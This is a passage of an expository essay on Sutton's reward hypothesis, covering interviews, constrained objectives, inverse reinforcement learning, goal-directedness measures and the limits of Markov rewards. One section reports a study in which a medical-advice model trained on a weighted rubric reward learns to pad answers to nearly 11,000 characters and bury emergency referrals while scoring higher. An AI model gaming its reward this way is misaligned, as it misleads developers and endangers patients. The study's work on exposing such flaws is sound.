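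In 2023 he discussed the human case with Julia Haas, a philosopher of mind at DeepMind. According to Taha, they distinguished reward from pleasure and pain, since an athlete may put up with pain in training for a later achievement, but they disagreed about how the two are related. They also applied reward to morality, since someone may take their litter home partly because other people approve. They added that people don't choose what motivates them, so a person who loves pizza can't simply decide to dislike it. This fits the word "received" in Sutton's sentence.

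The litter example is a bet only if someone names the reward in advance. If the reward is approval, we would expect people to leave more litter when the beach is empty. If the empty beach stays tidy, a defender can save the hypothesis by adding an inner reward for a clear conscience, but this makes it harder to test.

In his 2025 interview with Patel, Sutton applied the hypothesis to large language models, which learn by predicting text. He said they have no goal. When Patel suggested that their goal is to predict the next word, Sutton disagreed because predicting words doesn't influence what comes next in the world. He argued that without a goal, nothing makes one reply better than another, whereas in reinforcement learning "the right thing to do is the thing that gets you reward".

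Patel then brought up models that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton conceded that a model can have the goal of finding a proof in mathematics, but he thought learning how the physical world responds was different. With this concession, his complaint applies to training by imitation. A developer who then trains a language model with rewards gives it a goal by Sutton's own standard.

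### The bet in 2025 and 2026

If almost any reward can lead to intelligence, an intelligent machine may still do nothing that people want, as in the example of the pebble company. Silver and Sutton address this problem in a 2025 essay on what they call the era of experience. In a passage quoted in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, they admit that pursuing a single reward signal does not, on the surface, seem to suit a general-purpose AI that users can steer. They suggest an adaptable reward, which a neural network would compute from the agent's interactions with both the user and the environment. The agent would still maximize one number, but what that number measured would depend on the user.

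Sutton has put more weight on rewards that come from inside the agent. In *对话强化学习之父萨顿*, a July 2026 interview for the Chinese outlet Yicai, Jin Yezi (金叶子, 2026) asked him why no AI could do what a baby does when it crawls around examining toys. He answered that a baby senses how much it is still learning and moves on when a toy becomes boring. An agent that could measure its own learning progress could use it as an internal reward. The agent would still have to weigh this reward against the reward for the task, or it might keep exploring when it should be working.

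At a conference in Shanghai the same week, Sutton described a design called OaK, for "options and knowledge". Hu Hanyan (胡含嫣, 2026) reported in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化* that the agent would develop from actions, observations and reward alone, and would set its own subproblems. Sutton said he could not yet build it, and that human-level AI might take another 5, 10 or 20 years.

Both men have founded companies on these ideas. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Sutton had left John Carmack's company Keen to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a Sequoia Capital podcast about the new company, Oak Lab, Sutton again called having a goal a central part of the mind. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, aims to reach superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing programs.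 It is worth $5 billion, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026). The money shows that investors take the bet seriously, but whether the bet succeeds will depend on what the agents can do.

### Research advice or a universal claim

Csaba Szepesvári, a colleague of Sutton's at the University of Alberta, offers two interpretations of the hypothesis. In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020), he adopts the one that treats it as advice to concentrate on problems with a single objective, because researchers will make the fastest progress that way given the present state of the field. The narrower interpretation is that one reward function suffices for any problem people want an intelligent agent to solve.

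A single problem that no reward function captures would refute the narrower claim. Szepesvári thinks problems with constraints, in which an agent must maximize one quantity while keeping another above a threshold, directly contradict it.

Such counterexamples don't refute the advice, since it can be sensible to study simple problems first even if harder ones exist. A record of wasted effort would count against it, for example if methods for one objective proved useless as soon as a second was added, or if groups that started with several objectives made more progress.

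Szepesvári's own evidence mostly favors the advice. He describes a way to reuse single-objective methods on constrained problems, in which the agent improves its behavior using a weighted sum of the rewards while a faster process keeps adjusting the weights. He tried this on a toy problem with one state and two actions, where it worked but converged slowly and with oscillations that worried him. He knew of no complete proof that it works in general.

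He also says that the problems people want to solve are usually easiest to specify with several objectives. A self-driving car, for instance, has to balance safety, efficiency and comfort. Even if one number could represent the right balance, someone would still have to find it.

### Rewards that exist, rewards people can write down, rewards agents can learn from

Arguments about the hypothesis often fail to separate three claims: that a suitable reward exists, that somebody can write it down or build something that computes it, and that an agent with realistic amounts of time, memory and data can learn from it. Sutton's sentence, taken literally, makes only the first claim, but an engineer needs all three to be true.

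*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a 2026 study of language models that give medical advice, shows how much the first two can differ. No program can check whether medical advice is good the way a proof checker can check a mathematical proof, so developers often write a rubric, a checklist of criteria for each question. A second language model judges which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted sum of the criteria met, scaled to between 0 and 1.

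*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports the results of training Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, on such rewards. Another language model, from a different company than the training judge, scored Qwen3-4B's answers for coverage and appropriateness. Coverage measures how well an answer meets a detailed rubric of the kind used in training. Appropriateness measures whether it meets criteria written by practicing physicians and not used in training, such as whether an emergency referral is clear. The table gives averages over three training runs for each reward.

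| Reward used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum of criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, answers 42 percent shorter | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Same criteria in groups, all of a group required | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, judged as a whole | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with conditions for failure | 35.0 | 36.8 |

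With the ordinary weighted sum, the model covered more of the rubric, but its appropriateness fell by more than half and its answers became about four times as long. It replied to "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was that the answer should not bury the referral in verbose text.

A weighted sum lets an answer make up for a serious omission with easy points. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, one of which is advice to call an ambulance. An answer that leaves out this advice but adds two harmless tips from the rubric scores 0.1 higher than one that gives the advice without the tips. The researchers found this incentive before training anything, by editing the original model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming a relevant item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points on average.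 Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a paraphrase changed it. The reward was therefore flawed regardless of which learning algorithm was used.

Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Under this reward, the model gets credit for a group only if it meets every criterion in it, so easy points within the group can't make up for a missing referral. Cutting the length or changing the weights had almost no effect. A single number forces a designer to settle trade-offs, but the designer can settle them badly. Giving every criterion a fixed weight lets the model trade one for another in ways that no physician would accept.

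The results are limited because language models did the scoring, there were no follow-up questions, and the original model scored high on appropriateness partly by giving cautious answers that met few of the detailed criteria. But two judges who compared answers without a rubric also preferred the original model to the one trained on the weighted sum, one in about 66 percent of medical cases and the other in about 94 percent. The same kind of reward improved answers in creative and other writing.

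None of this counts against the existence of a suitable reward. All the alternatives in the table are single numbers too, and a panel of physicians who scored every answer consistently might supply a better one. But the panel would have to score 153,600 answers per run (300 steps, with 64 questions per step and 8 answers per question). The study also complicates Sutton's remark to Patel that the right thing to do is whatever gets reward, because by that standard the 11,000-character reply was an improvement.

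A reward can also be easy to write down and almost impossible to learn from. For example, a lock might open after 20 correct turns, each left or right, with a reward of 1 only for opening it. There are 2²⁰ possible sequences, a little over a million, and each failed attempt rules out only one. If the lock instead gave a small reward for each correct turn and reset after a wrong one, 21 attempts would always be enough.

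Silver and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They don't guarantee how much experience a learner will need, and they accept that people can construct environments where learning fails. A newborn gazelle that meets a lion has no time to learn, so evolution has to supply some of its knowledge. But they reply that an agent can learn from much more than its reward. It can predict what it will observe, watch other agents, and use its own forecasts of future reward as feedback before the reward arrives. Patel asked Sutton how this could work for a founder whose start-up may pay off only after ten years. Sutton answered that each sign of progress raises the founder's estimated chance of success, and that this rise reinforces the steps that led to it.

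Littman is less confident about present methods. In an October 2026 interview, *From teaching machines to teaching people* (Scallan, 2026), he called the amount of data these systems need "exhausting". He said that learning from consequences works well in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof and the system can train on the result. He thought the field was still far behind on robots that have to find their way around someone's house. Warehouses full of robots can gather experience, but in his view too slowly, because homes contain too many special cases.

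## The reading on which it is trivial

Suppose the office robot drives into a wall and keeps pushing until its battery dies. A visitor concludes that it has no goal. A defender of the reward hypothesis could answer that the robot's goal was to push against the wall, and write down a reward that this behavior maximizes. If the defender may always choose the reward after seeing the behavior, nothing the robot does could count against the hypothesis.

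People sympathetic to the hypothesis accept the premise of this charge. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) write that every system with outputs can be understood as if it pursued a goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can be understood as having the goal of doing so, and a rock as having the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Bowling is a co-author, as are Satinder Singh and Doina Precup, who helped propose the reward-is-enough hypothesis.

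### Three rewards that fit almost anything

The quickest way to fit a reward to any behavior is to make the reward constant. A reward of 0 on every step makes every policy optimal. So does a reward of 1 on every step if the run never ends, but if the agent can end the run, policies that prolong it collect more total reward.

This is a practical problem in inverse reinforcement learning. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), characterized all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal, and zero is always among them. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, they therefore turned the search into an optimization problem. They looked for the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin, and a reward of zero gives a margin of zero.

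The constant reward is also a poor way to express a goal, because it makes pushing against the wall and driving to the charger equally optimal. Bowling and colleagues require a reward to rank policies as the goal does, and by that standard a constant reward expresses only indifference among all policies.

A compliance reward avoids this defect. It pays 1 whenever the agent does what some chosen policy would do, and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.9, an agent that always complies gets a return of 10. If it deviates on the first step and complies from then on, it gets 9. If it deviates only on the second step, it gets 9.1. The chosen policy is now strictly better than any policy that departs from it along the way. (The exception is a policy that tosses a coin between two actions. Its value is an average of the values of the fixed choices, so it can tie with the best of them but never beat it.)

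Bowling and colleagues object that goals defined by behavior leave too little to compute, and this objection applies in full to this reward. To write a compliance reward for good chess, someone would first have to know a good move in every position. The agent would never need to look ahead, because the action with the highest immediate reward is always the right one. If this counted as achieving a goal in McCarthy's sense, an agent that only read moves off a list would count as intelligent.

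The remaining construction starts from a utility function u, which represents what somebody wants by assigning a number to every history. The reward at each step is how much that step changes u. For the goal "ring the bell exactly once", u is 1 for histories with exactly one ring and 0 for all others.

| Step | Action | Rings so far | Utility of the history | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
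| 1 | Quiet | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Bell | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| 3 | Quiet | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | Bell | 2 | 0 | −1 |

The rewards add up to 0, the utility of the whole history. The two always match if the empty history has utility 0, because each intermediate utility is added at one step and subtracted at the next. The sum has to be undiscounted, though. With γ = 0.9, the same rewards total 0.9 − 0.729 = 0.171, so ringing twice would score higher than not ringing at all. A designer who has to discount can cancel the effect by giving a reward of 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11 for the first ring and −1/0.729 ≈ −1.37 for the second.

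Unlike a compliance reward, this one leaves the agent something to work out, such as the need for a key when the bell is behind a locked door. But ringing the bell brings +1 the first time and −1 the second, so the reward depends on history. Remembering the number of rings is enough to compute it here, but Bowling and colleagues point out that in other cases neither the agent nor an outside observer with limited resources may be able to remember enough. It is then somewhat hard to call the reward "received," as Sutton's sentence does.

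### What "trivially" already assumes

Bowling and colleagues themselves say that under their interpretation the hypothesis holds "trivially" by this construction, provided the preferences have a utility function. That is a substantial condition. A utility function assigns each outcome a number so that ranking lotteries by their average number matches the ranking of the person with the goal. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, such a function exists only if the preferences satisfy four requirements. The person must be able to compare every pair of lotteries. The preferences must not go in circles. Mixing the same third outcome into two lotteries must not change which is preferred. And any outcome ranked between two others must be exactly as good as some mixture of those two.

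A simple example of a goal that fails is a manager's wish for a fire drill to be unpredictable. The manager prefers a 50 percent chance that the bell rings today to both a certain ring and certain silence. The expected utility of that chance is the average of the utilities of ringing and silence, which cannot exceed both. No u represents this preference, so there is no change in u to give as reward.

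The robot that tosses the coin for the manager is still optimal under a reward that is always zero, so it fits the claim that every behavior maximizes some reward. But the manager's goal is a counterexample to the claim that every goal has a reward that ranks lotteries as the goal does. Since the charge of emptiness is about behavior and Sutton's sentence is about goals, the charge succeeds only if the goal has to be inferred from the behavior, with no independent way to find out what the agent or its designer wanted.

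A defender might still rescue the manager's goal by describing the outcomes in more detail. "A ring that nobody could foresee" is then a different outcome from "a ring that everyone expected", and it can have a higher utility. But if defenders may redescribe outcomes without limit, no preference will violate the requirements.

### The older dispute about expected utility

Expected utility theory has long faced the same difficulty. The theory is supposed to rule out some patterns of choice. Suppose someone will pay a cent to swap a banana for an apple, another to swap the apple for a cherry, and a third to swap the cherry for a banana. After three trades they have the banana they began with and three cents less. No ranking of the fruits is consistent with these trades. But a utility function over whole histories can assign 1 to the history in which the person makes all three trades and 0 to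 every other history, so that making the trades maximizes utility.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used this freedom against a common argument that a very capable AI system will avoid choices that waste its resources, so it will behave like a maximizer of expected utility and therefore pursue goals in a dangerous way. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reduces Shah's reply to two premises: any behavior maximizes some utility function, and not all behavior is goal-directed. Maximizing some utility function therefore does not make a system goal-directed. Shah gives the example of a robot that constantly twitches. A utility function can reward each twitch, but the robot isn't trying to do anything, and it would not defend itself against someone who wanted to switch it off.

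According to the comment, the argument is sound but misses a connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021) also argues against Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. She defines goal-directed behavior as consistently doing whatever makes certain favored outcomes more likely, which the twitching robot does not do. Training is one possible connection. If developers score a system on the results it brings about, they will mark it down for paying to go in circles, even if doing so maximizes some utility function over histories. That is a good reason to expect goal-directed machines, but it depends on how people train them. It doesn't refute Shah, who claimed only that coherence by itself can't establish that machines will be goal-directed.

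An empty framework can still be useful. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan compare the reward hypothesis to the Church–Turing thesis, which says that anything that can be computed can be computed by a certain simple kind of machine. They see both as commitments that a field makes before its research begins. A field can work productively within such a commitment for decades, but researchers can't cite the fact that everything fits as evidence that the commitment is true.

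### Ways to restore the content

The most direct remedy is to limit what the reward may depend on. Suppose a robot can stay where it is or move between the kitchen and the lobby, and it paces back and forth all day. A compliance reward makes pacing the best policy if the reward may depend on the action, but no reward makes pacing strictly best if it may depend only on the room the robot is in after each step. For example, with a reward of 1 for the kitchen, 0 for the lobby and γ = 0.9, a robot that starts in the kitchen gets a discounted return of 10 by staying and about 4.74 by pacing. Equal rewards for the two rooms only produce a tie. Under this restriction, the claim that the robot paces because pacing is what gets reward could be false.

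What the limit rules out depends on how the state is described. If the robot has an odometer and its reading is part of the state, a reward for each additional meter brings pacing back. A limit can also exclude too much. If the reward may depend only on the latest step, no reward can express some goals, which makes the hypothesis false rather than trivial.

Another remedy is to require the reward to be simpler than the behavior it explains. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns this into a calculation. It describes a system either as a device, by a rule that maps inputs to outputs, or as an agent, by the function it optimizes. Each kind of description starts with a probability of one half, which is then updated on observed behavior. In the idealized version, every extra bit in a description halves its weight.

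A falling stone counts as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. For a thermostat, the two descriptions are about equally long. For the network that chose moves in DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, the device description is an enormous list of apparently arbitrary weights, while "it wants to win at Go" is short. Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle moving around a grid with four colored balloons. They allowed four goals, one for each balloon, and compared them with the about 280 trillion rules that choose a move from the previous move and the cell ahead. Some paths were better explained by a goal and others by a rule.

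A short description can specify a long policy indirectly, so a compliance reward may pass this test even though it has to contain the whole policy. "Make whatever move is best for winning at Go" is a rule from inputs to outputs, and it is hardly longer than the goal. Orseau and colleagues recognize that, if only length counts, describing an agent as a device adds at most a fixed amount to the description, namely the length of a program that works out what the agent would do. They suggest also counting computing time, which penalizes a rule that has to solve the game before every move.

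Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, find a deeper problem when the agent makes mistakes. An observer then has to infer both a reward and a planner, meaning the possibly biased process that turns the reward into behavior. Any such pair describes the agent's policy, so it can't be much simpler than the policy. But several empty pairs are almost as simple. One combines a reward of zero with a planner that follows the policy whatever the reward. Another combines the compliance reward with a planner that looks one step ahead. A third combines the negative of the compliance reward with a planner that tries to minimize reward. A pair that correctly separated the agent's values from its mistakes would contain additional information, so Armstrong and Mindermann expect it to be more complex. Preferring the simplest explanation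 would therefore favor the empty pairs. Part of their argument is informal, because simplicity depends on the programming language used for the description.

The remaining remedy is to test the reward in new environments. If an electrician swaps the robot's left and right motors, the compliance reward predicts that the robot will keep sending the same commands, while the charger reward predicts that it will send different ones and still reach the charger. The constant reward makes no prediction. The compliance and charger rewards both fit the old behavior perfectly, but at most one of them can fit the new behavior.

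Zachary Kenton and colleagues build on this idea to define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions had different effects. *discovering agents*, a page on the discussion site LessWrong, quotes their example of a heater that someone alters so that it cools the room. The thermostat still turns the heater on when the room is cold, so the thermostat alone isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent. Likewise, most systems trained by reinforcement learning would change their policy only if someone retrained them, so Kenton and colleagues count the training process as the agent.

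Armstrong and Mindermann grant that watching a perfectly rational agent in enough environments reveals its reward, apart from differences that don't affect its choices. If nobody knows how rational the agent is, these observations are not enough to identify its reward, because any failure to adapt might be a change of goal or a mistake.

### Measuring goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) ask how well a goal predicts a system's behavior, rather than whether the system has a goal. They call their measure maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). In their main example, a mouse stands in the middle of a row, with cheese equally likely to be on the left or the right. The mouse sees the cheese and goes one way. The candidate utility is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

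The calculation doesn't assume that the mouse is competent. For each average utility the mouse could achieve, it uses the policy that achieves that average and is otherwise as random as possible. In this example, the probability of each action is proportional to e^(β × utility), where a larger β means a more competent mouse. The calculation then uses the β that best predicts the mouse's choices. The prediction's score is the average logarithm of the probability given to those choices, minus the score of a pure guess.

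If the mouse goes to the cheese 80 percent of the time, the best prediction has β = ln 2 and scores 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50. A 50/50 guess scores ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69. MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese has the maximum MEG, 0.69, and one that moves at random has an MEG of 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also has an MEG of 0.69, because MEG measures how unlikely the result is to be an accident, whether the mouse seeks the cheese or avoids it.

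This rules out the constant reward. If every action brings the same utility, the most random policy just guesses uniformly among the actions, so MEG is 0 for every mouse. The compliance reward is harder to exclude. MacDermott and colleagues note that if the utility may depend on the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. They therefore measure goal-directedness with respect to a chosen set of variables, which can leave out the actions. When they don't know the utility, they take the highest score that any utility function of those variables achieves. The table applies this definition to three mice.

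| Mouse | Utility depends on getting the cheese | Utility depends on where the mouse ends up | Utility depends on where the mouse and the cheese are |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always goes to the cheese | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Always goes left | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Moves at random | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The mouse that always goes left scores zero for goal-directedness if utility depends only on the cheese, and gets the top score if it depends only on the mouse's position. Any fixed rule gets the top score in the last column, because a utility function that depends on both positions can reward exactly what the rule does. For the same reason, MacDermott and colleagues see little point in measuring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it produces. A low score can also mislead, because the system may be pursuing something that nobody thought to measure.

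Even with sensible variables, the best-fitting goal can differ from the one the designer set. MacDermott and colleagues computed optimal policies in a small grid world with a cliff and widened the goal region from one square to four. MEG measured against the true reward fell, because an easier task gives less evidence of deliberate pursuit. MEG stayed high when they used a neural network to search for the utility function. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal that included only those squares predicted its path better than the true reward did.

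Later work has tried to separate goals from ability. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) gives language models a goal and measures how fully they use their abilities to pursue it. It infers those abilities from simpler subtasks, so a model that could do every part of a job but neglects some of them gets a low score. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines tests in altered environments with probes, classifiers used to detect information in a model's internal states. Probes could help to choose the variables, since they might show whether the system represents the cheese at all.

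Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such measure can be objective. They argue that in a maze without cheese, every behavior is equally directed toward cheese, since every behavior has a MEG of 0 and 0 is then also the highest possible score. That seems a weak objection to a measure of evidence, because a maze without cheese gives no evidence about whether a mouse wants any. Their objection that goals can always be distinguished more finely is stronger. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece, any piece, or just to stop being hungry, and a tennis player may want to win or to win by a wide margin. In each case, the possible goals predict the same behavior until someone arranges a situation that separates them.

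Abel and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about agency in general. They argue that whether a system meaningfully pursues a goal depends on a principle the observer has to supply, and they call the choice of principle arbitrary. Calling it arbitrary goes too far if the observer has to choose before the test. Someone who says in advance that the mouse is after the cheese, and not the left end of the row, will be wrong if the cheese is moved to the right and the mouse still goes left.

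## The reading on which it is false

The reward hypothesis becomes a precise claim if the designer cannot change the environment's states, actions or discount factor. The claim is then that every goal can be expressed by a Markov reward, and a single goal that no such reward expresses is enough to refute it.

That goal can't be a single policy with a definite action for every state, because a compliance reward can express any such policy. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* (2023), Skalse and Abate instead define a goal as a ranking of all policies, because a learner in a complex environment seldom finds the best policy, and so the reward also has to rank the imperfect policies it finds. In the 2022 workshop version, *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, they claimed to have disproved the hypothesis. In the 2023 version they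 claim only that Markov rewards can't express most goals of three kinds. This narrower claim fits the proofs better, because Sutton's sentence doesn't require the reward to be Markov.

### Two signs that must differ

A robot goes back and forth between a kitchen and a lobby. On each visit it sets the room's sign to red or blue, and its choice doesn't affect where it goes next. The manager wants the two signs to differ but doesn't care which room gets which color. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* gives an abstract version of this example, with two states, two actions and the task of using each action in exactly one state.

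If the robot starts in the kitchen and γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on every visit adds up to 5.26 for the kitchen and 4.74 for the lobby. Let a and b be the rewards for red and blue in the kitchen, and c and d the rewards for red and blue in the lobby. The last column shows one attempt, with a reward of 1 for red in the kitchen and for blue in the lobby, and 0 otherwise.

| Kitchen, lobby | Acceptable | Value | One attempt |
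| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red, blue | Yes | 5.26a + 4.74d | 10 |
| Blue, red | Yes | 5.26b + 4.74c | 0 |
| Red, red | No | 5.26a + 4.74c | 5.26 |
| Blue, blue | No | 5.26b + 4.74d | 4.74 |

The values of the two acceptable policies add up to 5.26(a + b) + 4.74(c + d), and so do the values of the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable policies had higher values than both unacceptable ones, the first sum would be larger, so no choice of a, b, c and d can rank the policies that way.

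The example also holds for any discount factor and any effects of the actions. By a standard theorem, a learner can get from any policy to an optimal one by changing the action in one state at a time, without lowering the value at any step. Changing one sign turns either acceptable policy into an unacceptable one. So if one acceptable policy is not optimal, some unacceptable policy is at least as good. If both are optimal, so are the unacceptable policies that combine the kitchen color of one with the lobby color of the other.

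Skalse and Abate's general rule is that a Markov reward can make a set of policies, and no others, optimal only if the set consists of all the policies that choose from a fixed list of permitted actions in each state. "Always go in the same direction" breaks this rule because the lists would have to include all four directions everywhere, which would also permit zigzags. "Play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" breaks it because a reward that makes all three actions optimal also makes it optimal to play rock every time.

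Abel, Dabney and colleagues' second example concerns policies that differ only in a room the agent never enters. Suppose the manager wants a robot that would switch on the light in a locked basement if it were down there. Every reward gives this robot the same value as one that would sit in the dark. Bowling and colleagues define goals by histories, so they don't count this preference as a goal. The manager could also change the test so that the robot starts in a random room, which might be the basement. A reward for switching on the light there would then give the two robots different values. A random start doesn't help with the signs, since it only replaces 5.26 and 4.74 with other numbers.

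### How often a reward is missing

The table also suggests how to search for a reward. A policy's value is a sum of the rewards, each weighted by its expected discounted number of visits. Requiring one policy to beat another therefore gives a linear inequality in the unknown rewards, and a computer can efficiently solve a list of such inequalities or show that no solution exists. Abel, Dabney and colleagues turned this into an algorithm for sets of acceptable policies. It only has to compare the acceptable policies with the unacceptable ones that differ from an acceptable one in a single state, because any path of improvements into the acceptable set passes through one of these. For the search to be efficient, the rewards must be free to take any value. If a designer may use only 0 and 1, finding a reward that satisfies a list of policy comparisons becomes NP-hard, so a fast general method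 would also solve a large family of problems for which no fast method is known.

They then ran the algorithm on small random environments, usually with four states, three actions and γ = 0.95. Such an environment has 3⁴ = 81 deterministic policies, and for each task they usually picked two at random as the acceptable ones. For each setting they drew 200 tasks and counted how many a reward function could express. They varied the number of states, the number of actions, the discount factor, the number of acceptable policies, the randomness of the transitions and how much the acceptable policies differed from one another.

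In nearly every setting, some tasks had no reward. More tasks had one under the weaker test, which allows acceptable policies to differ in value, than under the standard test. The share with a reward fell as the number of acceptable policies grew, and it fell most strikingly as those policies became less alike. This fits the signs example, where the acceptable policies differ in both rooms and their combinations prevent any reward from fitting the task. Abel, Dabney and colleagues warn that the trends may depend on the environments they chose.

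The results show that the problem isn't limited to one tiny environment, but they don't show what share of human goals can't be captured by a reward. A random pair of policies isn't much like a goal, since hardly anyone wants a robot to follow one of two arbitrary lists of moves and no other.

In another experiment, the algorithm found a reward that worked. The environment was the four-by-three grid with a goal square and a fire, and 35 percent of the agent's moves slipped sideways. Both acceptable policies were very cautious. Next to the fire, the agent always moved at a right angle to the goal and waited for a slip to carry it forward. A standard learning algorithm practiced for 250 episodes of ten steps, in 50 runs. With the designed reward, it quickly learned one of the two policies. With the usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it ended slightly short of matching either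 one perfectly, because that reward favors somewhat less cautious behavior.

### What a bit of memory costs

The usual reply to the signs example is to give the robot a memory. *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) revisits the example, and Bowling and colleagues report that a simple way of constructing new states resolves it. The robot needs only one bit of memory, which adds the color it last chose in the kitchen to the state. It then gets a reward of 1 whenever it gives the lobby the other color. Both acceptable policies are then worth 4.74, and both unacceptable ones are worth 0.

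The bit doubles the number of states from two to four, which raises the number of policies from 4 to 16. One of the new policies swaps the colors on every round and also earns 4.74, although the manager never said whether swapping was acceptable. The growth is faster in a larger building, where one extra bit takes a robot with ten locations and four actions from about a million policies to about a trillion. The robot also needs access to the bit. If only the manager's computer stores it, the robot finds that blue in the lobby earns 1 on some visits and 0 on others, and cannot tell why.

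The method predates the dispute, and *Implementation and Comparison of Solution Methods for Decision Processes with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2012) credits it to 1996 work by Bacchus and colleagues. That paper treats choosing a compact language for history-based rewards as the main difficulty. In *Reward Machines* (2020), the memory is a small automaton, which has a fixed number of modes, switches between them when certain events occur, and gives rewards that depend on the mode. If the environment has 100 states and the automaton has 5 modes, the learner must handle up to 500 combinations of state and mode.

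An automaton can distinguish two histories only if they differ in one of a finite list of patterns. It can track whether an agent passes through the kitchen before charging, but not whether it greets as many visitors in the afternoon as in the morning, unless the number of visitors has a limit, because a fixed number of memory states cannot count arbitrarily many visitors. Many practical goals need only a modest number of states. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) describes goals by logical formulas about time and shows that for some of them the number of states grows only in proportion to the length of the formula.

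Abel, Dabney and colleagues had expected this reply and answered that they were asking about Markov rewards on the states as given, and that history-based rewards raise the question of whether the states must also change. Both sides are right about the mathematics, because the signs example refutes the hypothesis if the states are fixed but not if the designer may add to them.

Miura (2023, *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*) handles the same example without memory, using two rewards and requiring a minimum total for each. One reward counts blue signs and the other is its negative. With γ = 0.9, the discounted blue count is 0 if both signs are always red, 10 if both are always blue, and 4.74 or 5.26 if they differ. Minimums of 2 for the count and −8 for its negative keep the count between 2 and 8, which only the two acceptable policies satisfy. Miura proves that enough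 rewards of this kind can pick out any set of deterministic policies, as long as no unacceptable policy makes exactly the same visits and choices as an acceptable one.

The result doesn't extend to robots that choose at random. A robot that picks each color by coin toss has an expected blue count of 5, so it passes, although its signs match half the time. By Miura's general condition, minimums cannot exclude a policy whose expected visits and choices are an average of those of acceptable policies, and this robot's are exactly halfway between those of the two acceptable policies.

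### Caution about risk

Skalse and Abate ask whether a Markov reward can make an agent cautious. Their example is a person who prefers a sure reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. As with the squirrel's nuts, taking the square root of the total captures this caution, because the sure reward is then worth 2.24 and the gamble is worth 1.66 on average.

Skalse and Abate prove that a Markov reward can't do this in general. If γ is at least 0.5 and a new reward ranks all possible histories in the same order as the old one, the two returns can differ only in scale and by a constant, so the new reward ranks gambles exactly as the old one did. The proof covers every sequence of states and actions, including those that a given environment makes impossible. In an environment that branches like a tree and never returns to an earlier state, a designer who knows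 all the branches can avoid the result, because each state has only one path leading to it. In other environments, the problem is completely solved if the agent remembers its total so far, as the squirrel does, and its reward is the increase in the square root of that total.

Some engineers define caution differently, by subtracting a penalty for variance, the average squared distance of the outcomes from their mean. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives a reward of 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses a further reward of 0 or 1. The table shows the scores of four rules for making this choice when both chance rewards are equally likely. Each score is the mean of the total reward minus 4 times its variance.

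| Rule for the choice | Possible totals | Mean | Variance | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always choose 1 | 1 or 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Always choose 0 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| Repeat the chance reward | 0 or 2 | 1 | 1 | −3 |
| Choose the opposite | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Choosing the opposite is best, but it requires remembering the chance reward. The best an agent without memory can do is always choose 1. Bowling and colleagues reply that adding the chance reward to the state solves the problem. The designer can then reward the agent with 1 for choosing the opposite and 0 otherwise.

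This recovers the best policy but not the ranking. A sure total of 0 has a score of 0. An even chance of 0.5 or 1.5 has a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.25, so its score is also 0. If a fair coin decides which of the two the agent gets, the mean is 0.5 and the variance is 0.375, so the score is −1. Under any reward, however much the agent remembers, the value of such a coin toss is the average of the values of its two results. So if a reward values the two results equally, it cannot rank the coin toss below them, as the score does.

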